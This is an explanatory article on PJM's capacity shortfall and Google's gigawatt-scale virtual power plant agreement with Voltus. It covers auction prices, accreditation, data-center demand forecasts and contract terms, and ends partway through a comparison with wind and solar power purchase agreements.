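# Google's 1-gigawatt virtual power plant agreement with Voltus in the PJM grid

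## What capacity is and why PJM is short of it

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid and wholesale power markets for 13 states, from Illinois to Virginia, and the District of Columbia. It is the largest grid region in the United States, serving about 67 million people, and has the world's densest cluster of data centers. Google is building more data centers there, and in October 2026 it agreed to fund over 1 gigawatt of capacity through Voltus, a company that pays homes and businesses to cut their use or supply battery power when the grid is strained. Capacity is a separate product in PJM, with its own market and price. In its last two capacity auctions, in December 2025 and July 2026, PJM could not buy as much as its reliability standard requires.

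### Energy and capacity

Energy is electricity used over time. Households buy it by the kilowatt-hour, and wholesale traders buy it by the megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours). Capacity is a commitment to supply power, or to cut demand, when the grid needs it most. It is measured in megawatts, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts.

A house might use 30 kilowatt-hours of energy on a hot July day, an average of 1.25 kilowatts. But between five and six in the evening, the air conditioner, oven and clothes dryer all run at once, and the house draws 6 kilowatts. Those 6 kilowatts are the household's demand for capacity, and somebody has to keep enough equipment ready to meet it, even if the grid needs all of that equipment for only a few hours a year. A neighbor who runs the dryer at midnight could use the same 30 kilowatt-hours but need only 3 kilowatts at the peak.

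The household pays for capacity indirectly. A load-serving entity, the utility or retail supplier that must cover its customers' capacity needs, pays PJM and recovers the money through its rates. At the latest auction price of $325 per megawatt-day, one kilowatt costs 32.5 cents a day, or about $119 a year. A supplier that had to hold 3 kilowatts for a household would pay about $30 a month if it bought everything at that price. Many suppliers do not, because they own power plants or have signed contracts at other prices. PJM (2026) pointed out when it announced the July results that capacity is only a fraction of wholesale costs, which also include energy and transmission, and that wholesale costs are only part of a retail bill. By late August, total wholesale costs for 2026 had reached $56.7 billion, up 46%, with energy and capacity both driving the increase, according to figures from PJM's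 market monitor in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026).

Capacity can come from electricity customers as well as power plants. In demand response, customers are paid to use less electricity from the grid when asked. A virtual power plant is a large number of small resources, such as batteries, thermostats and factory loads, that software coordinates so the grid operator can use them as one. Companies called aggregators, including Voltus, sign up customers, pool their flexibility and sell it. Demand response makes up about 5% of the capacity PJM has secured for the year starting in June 2028.

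### How PJM counts capacity

A plant that can produce 100 megawatts may sometimes produce nothing, so PJM rates each resource by how dependable it is at the times of highest risk and credits it with fewer megawatts than its full output. This credited amount is its accredited capacity, which PJM calls unforced capacity, or UCAP. Since the 2025/26 delivery year, the ratings have also accounted for the chance that many plants fail together, and a solar farm earns little credit for a winter peak at dawn. For the July 2026 auction, the reference plant PJM uses to set price limits had a rating of 79%, so 100 megawatts of its full output counted as 79 megawatts.

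The reserve margin is the percentage by which installed capacity exceeds the forecast peak. PJM's target for 2028/29 is 20%, or 120 megawatts installed for every 100 megawatts of expected peak demand. Averaged over all its resources, PJM credits about 78% of installed capacity, so those 120 megawatts count as 94 accredited megawatts. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) multiplies the forecast peak for 2028/29, 165,954 megawatts, by 0.9401 to get a reliability requirement of 156,013 megawatts. The requirement is lower than the peak because the discount on each plant already allows for breakdowns and bad weather.

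### How the capacity auction works

PJM buys most of its capacity in the Base Residual Auction, which covers a single delivery year running from June to May. It normally holds the auction about three years ahead, which in principle gives developers time to build. Repeated delays have pushed recent auctions much closer to the delivery year, and the July 2026 auction took place only 23 months before it.

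PJM's staff first forecast peak demand from weather, the economy and the equipment people own, then adjust the forecast for very large new customers. PJM has no waiting list of its own for these customers and depends on utilities to report them. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026), 12 utilities presented requests in September 2026, most of them for data centers. PJM then turns the forecast into the reliability requirement and draws a demand curve around it, which gives the price PJM will pay per megawatt at each quantity of capacity. The price falls as the quantity rises.

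Sellers then submit offers, each stating a number of megawatts and the lowest price the seller will accept. Most existing generators must take part. PJM also limits the prices they can offer when the region cannot meet its requirement without the three largest suppliers, as was the case in July. Some utilities stay outside the auction and arrange their own supply, which came to 10,864 accredited megawatts for 2028/29.

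PJM accepts offers starting with the cheapest until supply meets the demand curve. The price at that point is the clearing price, and every accepted seller receives it, including those that offered a lower price. A zone can have a higher price than the rest of the region if transmission lines cannot carry enough power into it.

Since the auction for 2026/27, a cap and a floor have limited the price the curve can set. PJM agreed on them with the governors of its states, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves PJM's market rules, accepted them for four auctions. For 2028/29 the cap was $325 per megawatt-day and the floor was $175. When capacity is so scarce that the curve would set a price above the cap, the price stays at the cap and PJM rejects any higher offer. PJM then holds smaller auctions before the delivery year so that it can buy more capacity or release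 some if its forecast has changed.

### Prices and shortfalls since 2024/25

The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), except the 2027/28 shortfall, which comes from an earlier PJM report. Prices are for the whole region, and the last column is the accepted supply multiplied by the clearing price.

| Delivery year | Clearing price ($ per MW-day) | Target reserve margin | Reserve margin obtained | Shortfall (accredited MW) | Supply × price ($ billion) |
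|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% | none | 2.2 |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% | none | 14.7 |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 (cap) | 18.6% | 18.9% | none | 16.1 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 (cap) | 20.0% | 14.9% | 6,517 | 16.4 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 (cap) | 20.0% | 14.7% | 6,831 | 16.4 |

The price rose more than ninefold in one step, between 2024/25 and 2025/26. Part of that was accounting. PJM introduced its stricter accreditation for 2025/26, and its own analysis found that this and related rule changes took about 2,600 megawatts off the supply it could count. Since then the price has sat at the cap, and its small movements say nothing about scarcity, because the cap shifts with the accreditation of the reference plant. (Some accounts give the 2027/28 shortfall as 6,623 megawatts, among them that of the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities.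 The difference is about 106 megawatts of customers who had committed to cut their use when prices rise, which PJM later subtracted from the requirement.)

For 2028/29, PJM has commitments for 149,182 accredited megawatts, a little over 4% less than its requirement of 156,013. The requirement comes from a planning standard that PJM calls one event in ten years. Under this standard, PJM should have enough capacity that it expects to run short and have to cut customers off on no more than one day in a decade, on average. Missing the requirement means that the expected number of days is higher, but blackouts are not certain or even likely in a given year. PJM still has a reserve margin of 14.7%, and a mild summer with few breakdowns could pass without trouble. PJM describes the situation as slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk.

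The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, hired the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics to model the coming decade under a range of assumptions about supply and demand. DiGangi (2026) reported in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* that, in the worst case, the region would run short on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times the standard. The 2028/29 shortfall does not imply shortages anywhere near that frequent.

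### How much demand is coming

For two decades, growth in peak demand was hardly a concern for PJM. Its record summer peak of 165,563 megawatts dated from 2 August 2006, and the highest hour of 2025 reached about 161,300. PJM broke the record on 2 July 2026, during a heat wave. Micek (2026), writing for S&P Global, reported PJM's preliminary estimate of 168,158 megawatts between five and six in the evening. The grid carried about 162,700 megawatts in that hour because PJM had called on roughly 6,000 megawatts of demand response. The estimate adds back what those customers would have used. PJM (2026) later told its members that an above-average share of generation had been out of service that day and that the federal government had granted emergency orders on power plant emissions and back-up generators.

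That record is higher than the 165,954-megawatt peak that PJM's auction used for 2028/29, two years later. The auction forecast assumes typical weather, and the reserve margin covers days with unusual weather. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in much of the region, noted that demand in the heat wave came within 1 gigawatt of PJM's extreme-weather forecast for the summer, a level with about a one-in-ten chance of being reached.

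PJM also projected that data-center demand would grow by up to about 30 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030, equal to 18% of the July record. In its January 2026 forecast, PJM (2026) projected that the summer peak for all customers in typical weather would rise by 65.7 gigawatts in ten years, to 222 gigawatts in 2036. That is growth of 3.6% a year, compared with 0.3% in the ten-year forecast PJM made five years earlier. Winter demand is growing even faster, since data centers run around the clock in every season. By August, PJM was telling FERC that data-center demand alone could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*.

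These numbers deserve some suspicion, partly because PJM's own executives have warned that the requests utilities pass on to them are unreasonably inflated, as Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* reported. A developer can request power from several utilities for a project it will build in only one place. PJM's January forecast was the first to require firm commitments, such as a signed construction agreement, before counting a large project in full in the near-term years. With that requirement and weaker assumptions about the economy and electric vehicles, PJM lowered its demand forecast for the summer of 2027 by about 4 gigawatts. This reduced the shortfall for that year to about 2.6 gigawatts without any new construction, Utility Dive reported.

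PJM's forecast for 2028 also fell, by 4.4 gigawatts, but the July auction still came in 6,831 megawatts short of a requirement based on the lower forecast. PJM plans to fill the gap with a one-time emergency purchase, the Reliability Backstop Procurement, using contracts of up to 15 years. It has moved the purchase to March 2027 and will recalculate the amount beforehand, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reported that after utilities cut their forecasts of large loads again in the autumn, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts instead of 6,800. If the need does fall that low, more than nine-tenths of the 2028/29 shortfall consisted of demand that will not arrive on time.

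The size of the shortage is disputed. In November the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone the December auction for 2029/30 until it had taken data centers out of the forecast. They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM's forecast peak for that auction was 171,916 megawatts, nearly 6,000 more than for the year before. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) make a more radical criticism in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to set its reserves and concluded that errors in it had cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells a competing model of the grid, which is a reason for caution but does not refute their conclusion.

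It is clearer that PJM's capacity is tightening than how much it will tighten. Demand has reached a record high, more data centers are still coming, and the reserve margin has fallen from above 20% to below 15% over four auctions.

### Why new power plants are slow to connect

High prices should attract new supply, but so far they have attracted very little. New plants and upgrades to old ones contributed 525 accredited megawatts to the July auction, down from 774 in the previous auction and 2,668 in the one before that, according to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. Total accepted supply rose by 3,733 megawatts, but mostly because PJM gave existing plants higher ratings and some plants that had skipped the previous auction returned.

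PJM investigated the causes after the first shortfall, as its rules require. Its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) identifies the surge in demand from data centers as the main cause. The report's discussion of supply begins with plant closures. Owners retired about 54 gigawatts of capacity between 2011 and 2023, much of it coal. New gas plants replaced many of the retired plants while demand was flat, so losing the surplus caused no problem until data centers increased demand.

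A developer who wants to replace that capacity must go through the interconnection queue, PJM's process for studying how a new plant would affect the grid and what upgrades it would require. PJM used to study projects one at a time and built up a notorious backlog. A plant aiming to run by June 2027 had probably entered the queue between 2015 and 2021, so its owner decided to invest long before capacity prices rose. PJM now studies projects in groups, gives priority to those that are ready, and expects new applicants to get through in one to two years.

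According to PJM, the delay now comes after projects finish their studies. About 57 gigawatts of projects have reached that point and have either signed or been offered a connection agreement, but many are stalled. One cause is permits, which account for 29% of the construction schedule changes PJM has logged since 2023. Another is the wait for gas turbines and for the large transformers that connect a plant to the grid, which has grown from 18 months to between three and four years. The full schedule for a new plant has grown from 24 months to 44. Since 2020, developers have canceled agreements covering about 24 gigawatts, more than half of it gas.

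PJM runs the queue, so it has an interest in finding that the queue is no longer the problem. Its own dates suggest that the old backlog did real damage, because projects that waited in the years before 2022 could have been running by now. The price cap may also have done some harm. PJM argues that the cap encourages plants near the border to sell to neighboring regions and discourages investors from building. But when PJM re-ran the July auction without the cap, using the same offers, it obtained barely any more capacity.

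Even if the queue moved faster, data centers could still be ready before the gas plants needed to supply them. PJM estimates that a data center drawing a gigawatt can be ready for power within 12 to 18 months, less than half the time it takes to build a gas plant to supply it.

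## What Google and Voltus agreed

Google is trying to fill part of that gap without waiting for power plants, by paying Voltus for capacity from homes and businesses. In June 2026, the companies announced an agreement for up to 100 megawatts over three years. In October, they announced that they had added about a gigawatt and extended the commitment through 2040. The contract is private, so public details come mostly from the companies' announcements and press interviews with Voltus's chief executive, Dana Guernsey.

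### The June agreement

In a "bring your own capacity" arrangement, a large electricity user pays for capacity to match its demand. Voltus launched a program under that name in September 2025 with Cloverleaf Infrastructure, which develops data center sites. According to the energy news outlet Latitude Media, a company that joins pays for a virtual power plant in the region where its data center needs electricity, and Voltus delivers the capacity to the load-serving entity there. On 2 June 2026, Google became the first customer Voltus has named. The two companies say no operator of very large data centers had directly funded a virtual power plant before.

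Voltus (2026) announced that it would pool up to 100 megawatts of accredited capacity "each year" for three years. Google's *We’ve signed a first-of-its-kind agreement with Voltus* gives 100 megawatts for the agreement as a whole, although Voltus's wording could mean 100 new megawatts annually, for a total of 300. Neither company has said how much Voltus must deliver at a minimum.

Google reduces power use at its own data centers under some utility contracts, and it could have done so here. But paying other electricity customers is often faster and cheaper, Google's head of data center energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, argued in Utility Dive's *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant in PJM* (2026), because computing hardware worth billions of dollars is useful to Google's customers only while it is running. Google chose Voltus partly because of its contract terms. Caroline Golin, Google's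 former head of global energy, said on a podcast that Voltus was the only provider in the region willing to bear the loss if PJM credited the resource with less capacity than expected, Latitude Media reported. The other providers also wanted Google's help in finding customers.

In September 2026, before it returned to Voltus, Google agreed to fund a second virtual power plant, in California, with the utility Pacific Gas & Electric. The utility described the program as a proof of concept for privately funded capacity, according to *Google bankrolls PG&E virtual power plant* (Martucci, 2026).

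### The size of the October expansion

On 22 October 2026 Google and Voltus announced what they called a one-gigawatt agreement. News accounts differ on whether that gigawatt includes the 100 megawatts from June. *Google and Voltus expand virtual power plant to 1GW in PJM* (Pattanaik, 2026) gave 1 gigawatt as the total. *Google funds a 1GW virtual power plant with Voltus in PJM* (Stan, 2026) attributed to the companies a more exact figure of 1,070 megawatts, added to the earlier 100. *Google Bets Big on Virtual Power Plants With 1 Gigawatt Voltus Deal* (Heatmap News, 2026), which drew on an interview with Guernsey, also described "another 1 gigawatt". *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW* (Howland, 2026) put the total above 1 gigawatt, which fits only if the June megawatts are counted separately. Ellen Zuckerman, who heads Google's energy market development for the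 Americas, said the company was expanding its commitment "tenfold", which fits either reading. The 1,070-megawatt figure is the better evidence because it is more exact, and on that basis the gigawatt is the addition, rounded down, and the total is 1,170 megawatts.

The June announcement described the first 100 megawatts as accredited, but the October coverage does not say how the companies measured the other 1,070. They probably used the same measure, since a load-serving entity must meet its obligation in accredited megawatts and gains nothing from capacity that PJM does not credit. If the figure instead describes the equipment's full output, PJM would count less of it. At 78%, PJM's average across all its resources, 1,070 megawatts would count as about 835, though PJM sets a separate rating for demand response.

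If all 1,170 megawatts are accredited, they would equal about a sixth of the shortfall in the auction for 2028/29. They are less than 1% of the capacity PJM has secured for that year, but the project is very large for a virtual power plant. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted about 37.5 gigawatts in roughly 2,000 virtual power plants across North America in 2025, as Heatmap News noted, an average of less than 20 megawatts each.

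PJM's rules did not require Google to make this purchase. PJM had proposed that new data centers supply their own capacity or risk losing grid power in emergencies, but FERC rejected the plan earlier in October, according to Canary Media's *Google plans big virtual power plant in energy-strapped PJM grid*.

### Who can take part and how they are paid

Voltus plans to enroll households, businesses and industrial sites across the PJM region. A household's battery might discharge during the evening peak, or its smart thermostat might let the house warm slightly on a hot afternoon. A business can turn down its cooling system, and a factory can temporarily change a process to use less power. When the grid is strained, Voltus signals the sites, and its software adjusts thousands of devices at once.

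In its June announcement, Voltus said that participants do not notice each adjustment. That is plausible for a thermostat that moves by a degree, but factory operators will notice when they have to interrupt work, and the payment has to be worth the disruption.

Participants receive Google's money through Voltus. Heatmap News described direct payments or credits on electricity bills, while Stan described direct payments and bill savings. A credit is a form of payment, but a saving may just be the lower bill from using less electricity. The companies have not published any rates or explained how much of the benefit comes from payments and how much from savings. For comparison, one kilowatt of accredited capacity was worth about $119 a year at the July auction price. If Google paid the same price and Voltus kept a share, a household that could reliably cut its use by one kilowatt would get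 less than that.

Guernsey told Canary Media that Google had also committed to entirely carbon-free capacity from the project, which rules out fossil-fueled backup generators. Many demand-response programs let a business keep running by switching from the grid to its own generator. Voltus normally does some of this, and its website offers to pay customers for shifting their use to batteries or "qualified generators". For Google's project, Voltus must instead find customers who can cut their use or who have batteries. "Carbon-free" here describes the equipment on the customer's site. A battery that charges from PJM's grid still stores electricity that came partly from gas and coal plants.

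Guernsey also said in the same interview that the gigawatt for Google must come on top of the capacity Voltus already offers in PJM's auction. Without this condition, Google could be paying for megawatts that PJM would have had anyway. This is the chief executive's description, and the companies have not published contract language defining what counts as additional.

### When deliveries start and how long they last

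Voltus expects to deliver the first capacity in 2027. Guernsey told Heatmap News that the first phase was already oversubscribed.

The schedule for the rest is less certain. Heatmap News reported that the companies plan to add the gigawatt over the next three or four years, while Canary Media reported that Google had shared no timeline. The estimate may have come from Voltus without Google's endorsement, but neither outlet explains the difference. A three- or four-year schedule would end in late 2029 or late 2030, so only part of the gigawatt could help in the 2028/29 delivery year, for which PJM is short of capacity.

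Google and Voltus have extended their commitment through 2040, according to Heatmap News. Canary Media reports that Voltus is also getting its customers to commit to cutting their use or supplying battery power through that year. Voltus's commitment to Google depends on these customers, because it can keep delivering capacity only if enough homes and businesses stay in the program.

Both promises are unusually long. A PJM capacity auction covers a single delivery year, so an aggregator that sells there cannot know what its customers' flexibility will earn a few years later. Guernsey argued that a long contract lets Google show utilities and state regulators that the capacity behind its data centers will last, and that more than a decade of dependable income gives customers a reason to invest in batteries. That incentive is especially important because the project excludes backup generators.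 But a business that enrolls in 2027 may close or move long before 2040, and Voltus would then have to replace it.

### Voltus

Voltus started in 2016 and is based in San Francisco, according to ESG Today's *Google Signs “Bring Your Own Capacity” Agreement with Voltus*. Canary Media put its current portfolio at more than 9 gigawatts of demand response and virtual power plants across the United States. If that figure is comparable with Wood Mackenzie's estimate of the North American total for 2025, Voltus manages around a quarter of that total.

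On 8 October 2026, two weeks before the larger Google deal, Voltus announced that it had raised $225 million. Generation Investment Management led the round with Activate Capital, an earlier backer, and the energy trader Vitol. Voltus expects to reach 20 gigawatts by 2030 and plans to run Bring Your Own Capacity in PJM and in MISO, the grid region to PJM's west. It took a decade to build its first 9 gigawatts and has about four years to add 11 more. The Google project would supply roughly a tenth of that growth. Latitude Media reported in June that Voltus was also considering selling capacity in PJM's Reliability Backstop Procurement.

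Voltus built its business on commercial and industrial customers and has relied on other companies to reach homes. In February 2026 it partnered with Octopus Energy's US business to add household devices in several markets, including PJM. In June it bought Brightfield AI, a battery startup. In August Sunrun, which installs solar panels and batteries on homes, agreed to support Voltus's programs for large data center operators, according to *US data centre power goes distributed* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). The partnerships let Voltus recruit households without selling to them one at a time. Voltus has not said how many of Sunrun's or Octopus's customers will take part in the Google project.

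As of late October, Google was the only data center developer that had publicly joined Voltus's Bring Your Own Capacity program, according to Canary Media.

### What the companies have not disclosed

No further announcement about the deal had followed by early December 2026, and several terms that would help outsiders judge it are still missing from the public accounts:

- The price Google pays. At the July auction price, 1,170 accredited megawatts would cost about $139 million a year, but a private contract can set a higher or lower price.
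- The share of Google's money that Voltus keeps, and the rates it pays to households and businesses.
- The penalties if the capacity falls short, both those Voltus would owe Google and any that participants would owe Voltus.
- How often and for how long Voltus can call on participants, and whether they can leave before 2040.
- How much of the capacity will come from homes, from businesses and from new batteries.

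The companies have not named locations within PJM either. Location affects the value of the capacity, since a factory in Illinois that uses less electricity may do little for a data center in northern Virginia if the transmission lines between them are full.

Google has not said which data centers the capacity is for, and Canary Media noted that it gave no details of how the project would offset demand at particular sites, existing or planned. Microgrid Knowledge's *Google Signs 100-MW Virtual Power Plant Deal with Voltus* pointed out that Google does not publish its data center capacity. Outsiders can therefore compare the 1,170 megawatts with PJM's shortage, but they cannot tell how much of the demand Google is adding to the grid it covers.

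## How a "bring your own new capacity" contract works

When Voltus launched Bring Your Own Capacity in September 2025, its partner Cloverleaf Infrastructure wanted utilities to connect its data center sites sooner. Cloverleaf's largest project, in Wisconsin, could draw up to 3.5 gigawatts by the end of 2030. St. John's *Can crowdsourcing help solve the data-center power crunch?* reports that Brian Janous, Cloverleaf's chief commercial officer, said he would take the project elsewhere if a utility asked him to wait seven years for a new gas plant. If Voltus could find the capacity within months, the utility might not need to ask him to wait that long.

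Voltus (2025) described the product at its launch as "market-accredited capacity" that a developer could bring to a utility. Accreditation gives the two sides a common unit. In Latitude Media's *Inside the first bring your own VPP program for data centers*, Guernsey explained that PJM and MISO already define capacity, which makes the product easier to sell there. Where utilities own the power plants and there is no capacity market, the parties would first have to agree on what they were trading.

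By October 2026, Guernsey was calling these deals "bring your own new capacity" contracts (Trabish, 2026, *What Google's virtual power plant in PJM says about the race*). The word "new", which also appears in PJM's proposals for data centers, describes the commitment and not necessarily the equipment. Olivia Wang, an analyst at the research firm Sightline Climate, told Energy Digital (2026) that the capacity comes from flexible loads already on the system. A warehouse freezer that has run for twenty years could therefore provide new capacity if its owner had never agreed to switch it off for the grid.

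### Who pays and who delivers

Google pays Voltus for an agreed amount of capacity, and Voltus passes part of the money on to its customers. A typical Voltus customer gets a quarterly check worth about 20% of its electricity bill, according to *Voltus Just Raised $225 Million to Pay You to Shift* (Shah, 2026). That figure covers Voltus's existing business, which is mostly commercial and industrial, and may not be a good guide to what Google's project will pay.

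Voltus also installs about $2,000 of equipment at every commercial site it recruits, because it cannot rely on utilities to share their meter data, said Jigar Shah, who used to run the US Department of Energy's loan office, in Latitude Media's *From PJM reform to VPPs* (2026). A factory that can cut its use by 100 kilowatts provides capacity worth about $11,900 a year at the July auction price, so the equipment pays for itself in about two months. A house that can cut 1 kilowatt provides $119 worth, so the same equipment would take 17 years to pay off. To enroll homes, Voltus therefore needs data from the smart meters that utilities have already installed, but Shah said New Jersey's utilities had shut off access to that data. Unless that changes, businesses will probably supply most of the early megawatts there.

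The capacity itself goes from the customers to a load-serving entity, through Voltus and PJM:

1. A customer promises Voltus that it will cut its use, or discharge a battery, when asked.
2. Voltus combines many of these promises and registers them with PJM.
3. PJM decides how many accredited megawatts the group is worth.
4. Voltus delivers those megawatts to a load-serving entity in the region where Google needs power, and the entity counts them toward the capacity it must have.

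Suppose PJM runs short of power on a hot afternoon and calls on Voltus for 100 megawatts. Voltus signals its customers, factories slow down, batteries discharge, and demand on the grid falls by 100 megawatts. A data center drawing 100 megawatts can then keep running. The factories leave power on the grid that they would otherwise have used, rather than sending electricity to the data center.

This works only when the grid is short of capacity. Johannes Pfeifenberger, a grid-planning expert at the consultancy Brattle, told St. John that customers scattered across a region cannot relieve an overloaded line or substation beside a data center. Guernsey agreed that a data center with that problem needs a different solution.

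Under this arrangement, Google can tell utilities and regulators that it has paid for capacity to match its new demand, though it receives no megawatts itself. Any reduction in its electricity bill depends on the load-serving entity, because data centers normally pay for capacity through their electricity rates. If the entity charges Google the full rate, Google pays for capacity twice, once through that rate and once through Voltus. A credit on Google's bill would solve this, but neither Google nor Voltus has described one.

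Google might accept paying twice if it could open a data center sooner. Janous calls the gap between what electricity costs and what the computing it powers is worth the "watt-bit spread." He told St. John that the market still undervalued capacity compared with what data centers would pay to move faster. Cloverleaf makes its money from that gap, but his claim is consistent with Google's own explanation for paying other customers, which is that its chips are too expensive to leave idle.

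### How the capacity could be counted

PJM's rules offer several ways to count the capacity, and they differ in who gets the benefit.

Customers who commit to cutting their electricity use can compete with power plants in PJM's capacity auction. PJM (2026) told FERC in April that it pays customers whose offers it accepts the same way it pays generators, and that it buys less generation as a result. If Voltus sold Google's megawatts in the auction, PJM would pay it the auction price, and Google's payment would be a subsidy on top of that. The entity that serves Google would get no special credit, because the capacity would help meet the whole region's needs.

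Guernsey's descriptions of the product do not fit this well. She told Latitude Media in 2025 that Voltus would sell the capacity outside the market at a higher value, and said in October 2026 that Google's gigawatt would be in addition to what Voltus offers in the auction.

**Transferring capacity to the load-serving entity.** In 2025, Google agreed to transfer accredited capacity from renewable energy projects, rather than a virtual power plant, to Indiana Michigan Power, the utility that will serve Google's $2 billion data center in Fort Wayne. The transfer reduces the capacity the utility must find for the site. Guernsey cited this agreement as a precedent but acknowledged that its structure differs from that of the Voltus agreement.

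How an entity uses the transferred megawatts depends on whether it relies on PJM's capacity auction. Utilities that stay outside the auction give PJM a Fixed Resource Requirement plan, which lists the resources they will use. PJM allows demand response in these plans, so a utility could add Voltus's megawatts and buy or build less of other capacity. An entity that relies on the auction would probably have to offer the megawatts there and use the revenue to offset its capacity bill. Capacity that Voltus sold "out of market" could therefore still enter the auction under another owner.

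A customer can lower its capacity charge by using less power in the region's highest-demand hours, because the charge depends partly on that usage, known as its peak load contribution. AEP Energy, a retail supplier, runs a program that helps customers predict those hours between June and September and cut their use. PJM also has a program called price responsive demand, in which customers automatically use less when prices rise. PJM lowers its demand forecast to reflect these cuts (PJM, 2022). The load-serving entity then buys less capacity, and the company running the program gets a bill credit for the savings.

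In both cases the customers reduce the amount of capacity the region needs, but Voltus has no accredited megawatts to hand over. The savings also go first to the supplier of the home or factory that cut its use, and that supplier may not serve Google.

The transfer best matches the public evidence, since Latitude Media reported direct delivery to the load-serving entity and Voltus described the June megawatts as accredited. The October gigawatt will probably follow the same route, since the companies presented it as an expansion of the June agreement. Nobody has said which load-serving entities will receive the capacity or whether they buy through the auction.

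Even if the transfer were completed, PJM would not tie the capacity to one data center when operating the grid. Pfeifenberger said in 2025 that grid operators would have to restructure their rules before a virtual power plant could directly reduce a data center's impact on the system. Without such rules, a factory's reduction in electricity use is linked to Google's demand mainly through contracts and the load-serving entity's accounts.

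Google's contract might also be useful in PJM's planned emergency purchase of capacity, the Reliability Backstop Procurement. The June draft of the rules would have reduced the amount PJM buys if utilities could show signed contracts for new capacity. Voltus (2026) asked PJM's board to state that new demand response qualifies. It also wanted data centers opening in 2027/28 to be able to bring their own capacity and, through state rules, avoid a share of the procurement's costs. Such a rule could make Google's contract more valuable to the utilities that serve it. But Voltus wrote about large loads in general, and PJM has amended its plan since.

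### Who loses if PJM credits less

Accreditation risk is the risk that PJM will credit a resource with fewer megawatts than the buyer and seller expected. PJM rated demand response at 92% for 2027/28, according to Energy Central's *PJM's ELCC Class Ratings Show the Vital Role of Demand Response*. At that rating, Voltus needs customers who can cut 109 megawatts to deliver 100 accredited megawatts. If PJM later lowered the rating to 80%, the same 109 megawatts of cuts would count for only 87, a shortfall of 13.

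Google would pay for 100 megawatts and get credit for 87 if it bore the risk of a lower rating. If Voltus bears that risk, it has to recruit customers with another 16 megawatts of flexibility, buy replacement capacity or accept a smaller payment. Replacing the missing 13 megawatts at the July auction price would cost about $1.5 million a year. The same rating change would leave a project of 1,070 accredited megawatts about 140 megawatts short, which would cost $16.6 million a year to replace.

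Caroline Golin, Google's former head of global energy, gave the fullest account of how the company chose Voltus on the January 2026 podcast that also featured Shah. Google sought proposals and spoke to about a dozen providers. Within PJM, she said, only Voltus would accept the accreditation risk, recruit all the customers itself and sign a contract that looked like "every other PPA we've ever signed". A PPA, or power purchase agreement, is the standard contract for buying electricity from a wind or solar farm. The other companies wanted Google to pay for more of the work of building the business.

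Golin said Google had already tried to fund weatherization, such as better home insulation, as a source of capacity but could not get it accredited. Insulation reduces a home's power use on hot afternoons, but without accredited megawatts, Google had no capacity to offer a utility.

Golin helped negotiate the contract, so she has a reason to present it as a good choice, and the losing companies have not given their side. Her explanation is still plausible, because Google buys large amounts of electricity under standard contracts, and a supplier that asks it to recruit homeowners is offering a very different kind of deal. But Voltus's advantage may not last. Shah replied that once one company works out a contract, its law firm tends to leak it and everyone else copies it.

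Golin spoke nine months before Google and Voltus extended their commitment through 2040. Voltus could make a reasonable guess at PJM's ratings over three years, but over more than a decade PJM could revise them many times as the mix of power plants and the hours of greatest risk change. The companies have not said whether Voltus carries the whole risk of revised ratings for the longer period. The chance that customers fail to cut their use is a separate risk.

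### What the gigawatt would earn in the auction

The price Google pays is not public, but the capacity auction provides a market benchmark. At $325 per megawatt-day, one accredited megawatt earns $118,625 a year. The 1,070 megawatts announced in October would earn about $127 million a year if all of them are accredited.

Donohue (2026), who manages PJM programs at Enel North America, another company that pools demand response, gives the same price per megawatt and explains that businesses in PJM's main program are paid based on it. Voltus would split the $127 million with its customers. By comparison, Howland reported that all demand response in PJM earned $523.6 million in 2025, although auction prices were much lower for the first five months of that year.

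Google may well be paying more than the benchmark. Guernsey said that Voltus sells this capacity at a higher value than the market offers. The cap also held down the auction price. PJM's simulation of the July auction without the cap produced a price of over $202,000 per megawatt-year, according to Donohue. At that price, 1,070 megawatts would cost about $216 million. But sellers often accept a lower price in return for many years of guaranteed income, and Google is offering a commitment through 2040.

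The same capacity would have earned very different amounts in recent auctions:

| Delivery year | Price ($ per MW-day) | One megawatt for a year | 1,070 megawatts for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | $10,556 | $11 million |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | $98,521 | $105 million |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | $120,147 | $129 million |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | $121,706 | $130 million |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | $118,625 | $127 million |

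### The comparison with wind and solar contracts

Guernsey has compared the new contracts to the power purchase agreements that she said "revolutionized" large wind and solar projects, Trabish reported. Under a typical agreement, a company or utility promises to buy a wind farm's electricity at an agreed price for 10 to 20 years. The developer takes that promise to a bank, which lends money for construction because it can estimate the farm's income. Google and other technology companies have signed many of these agreements.

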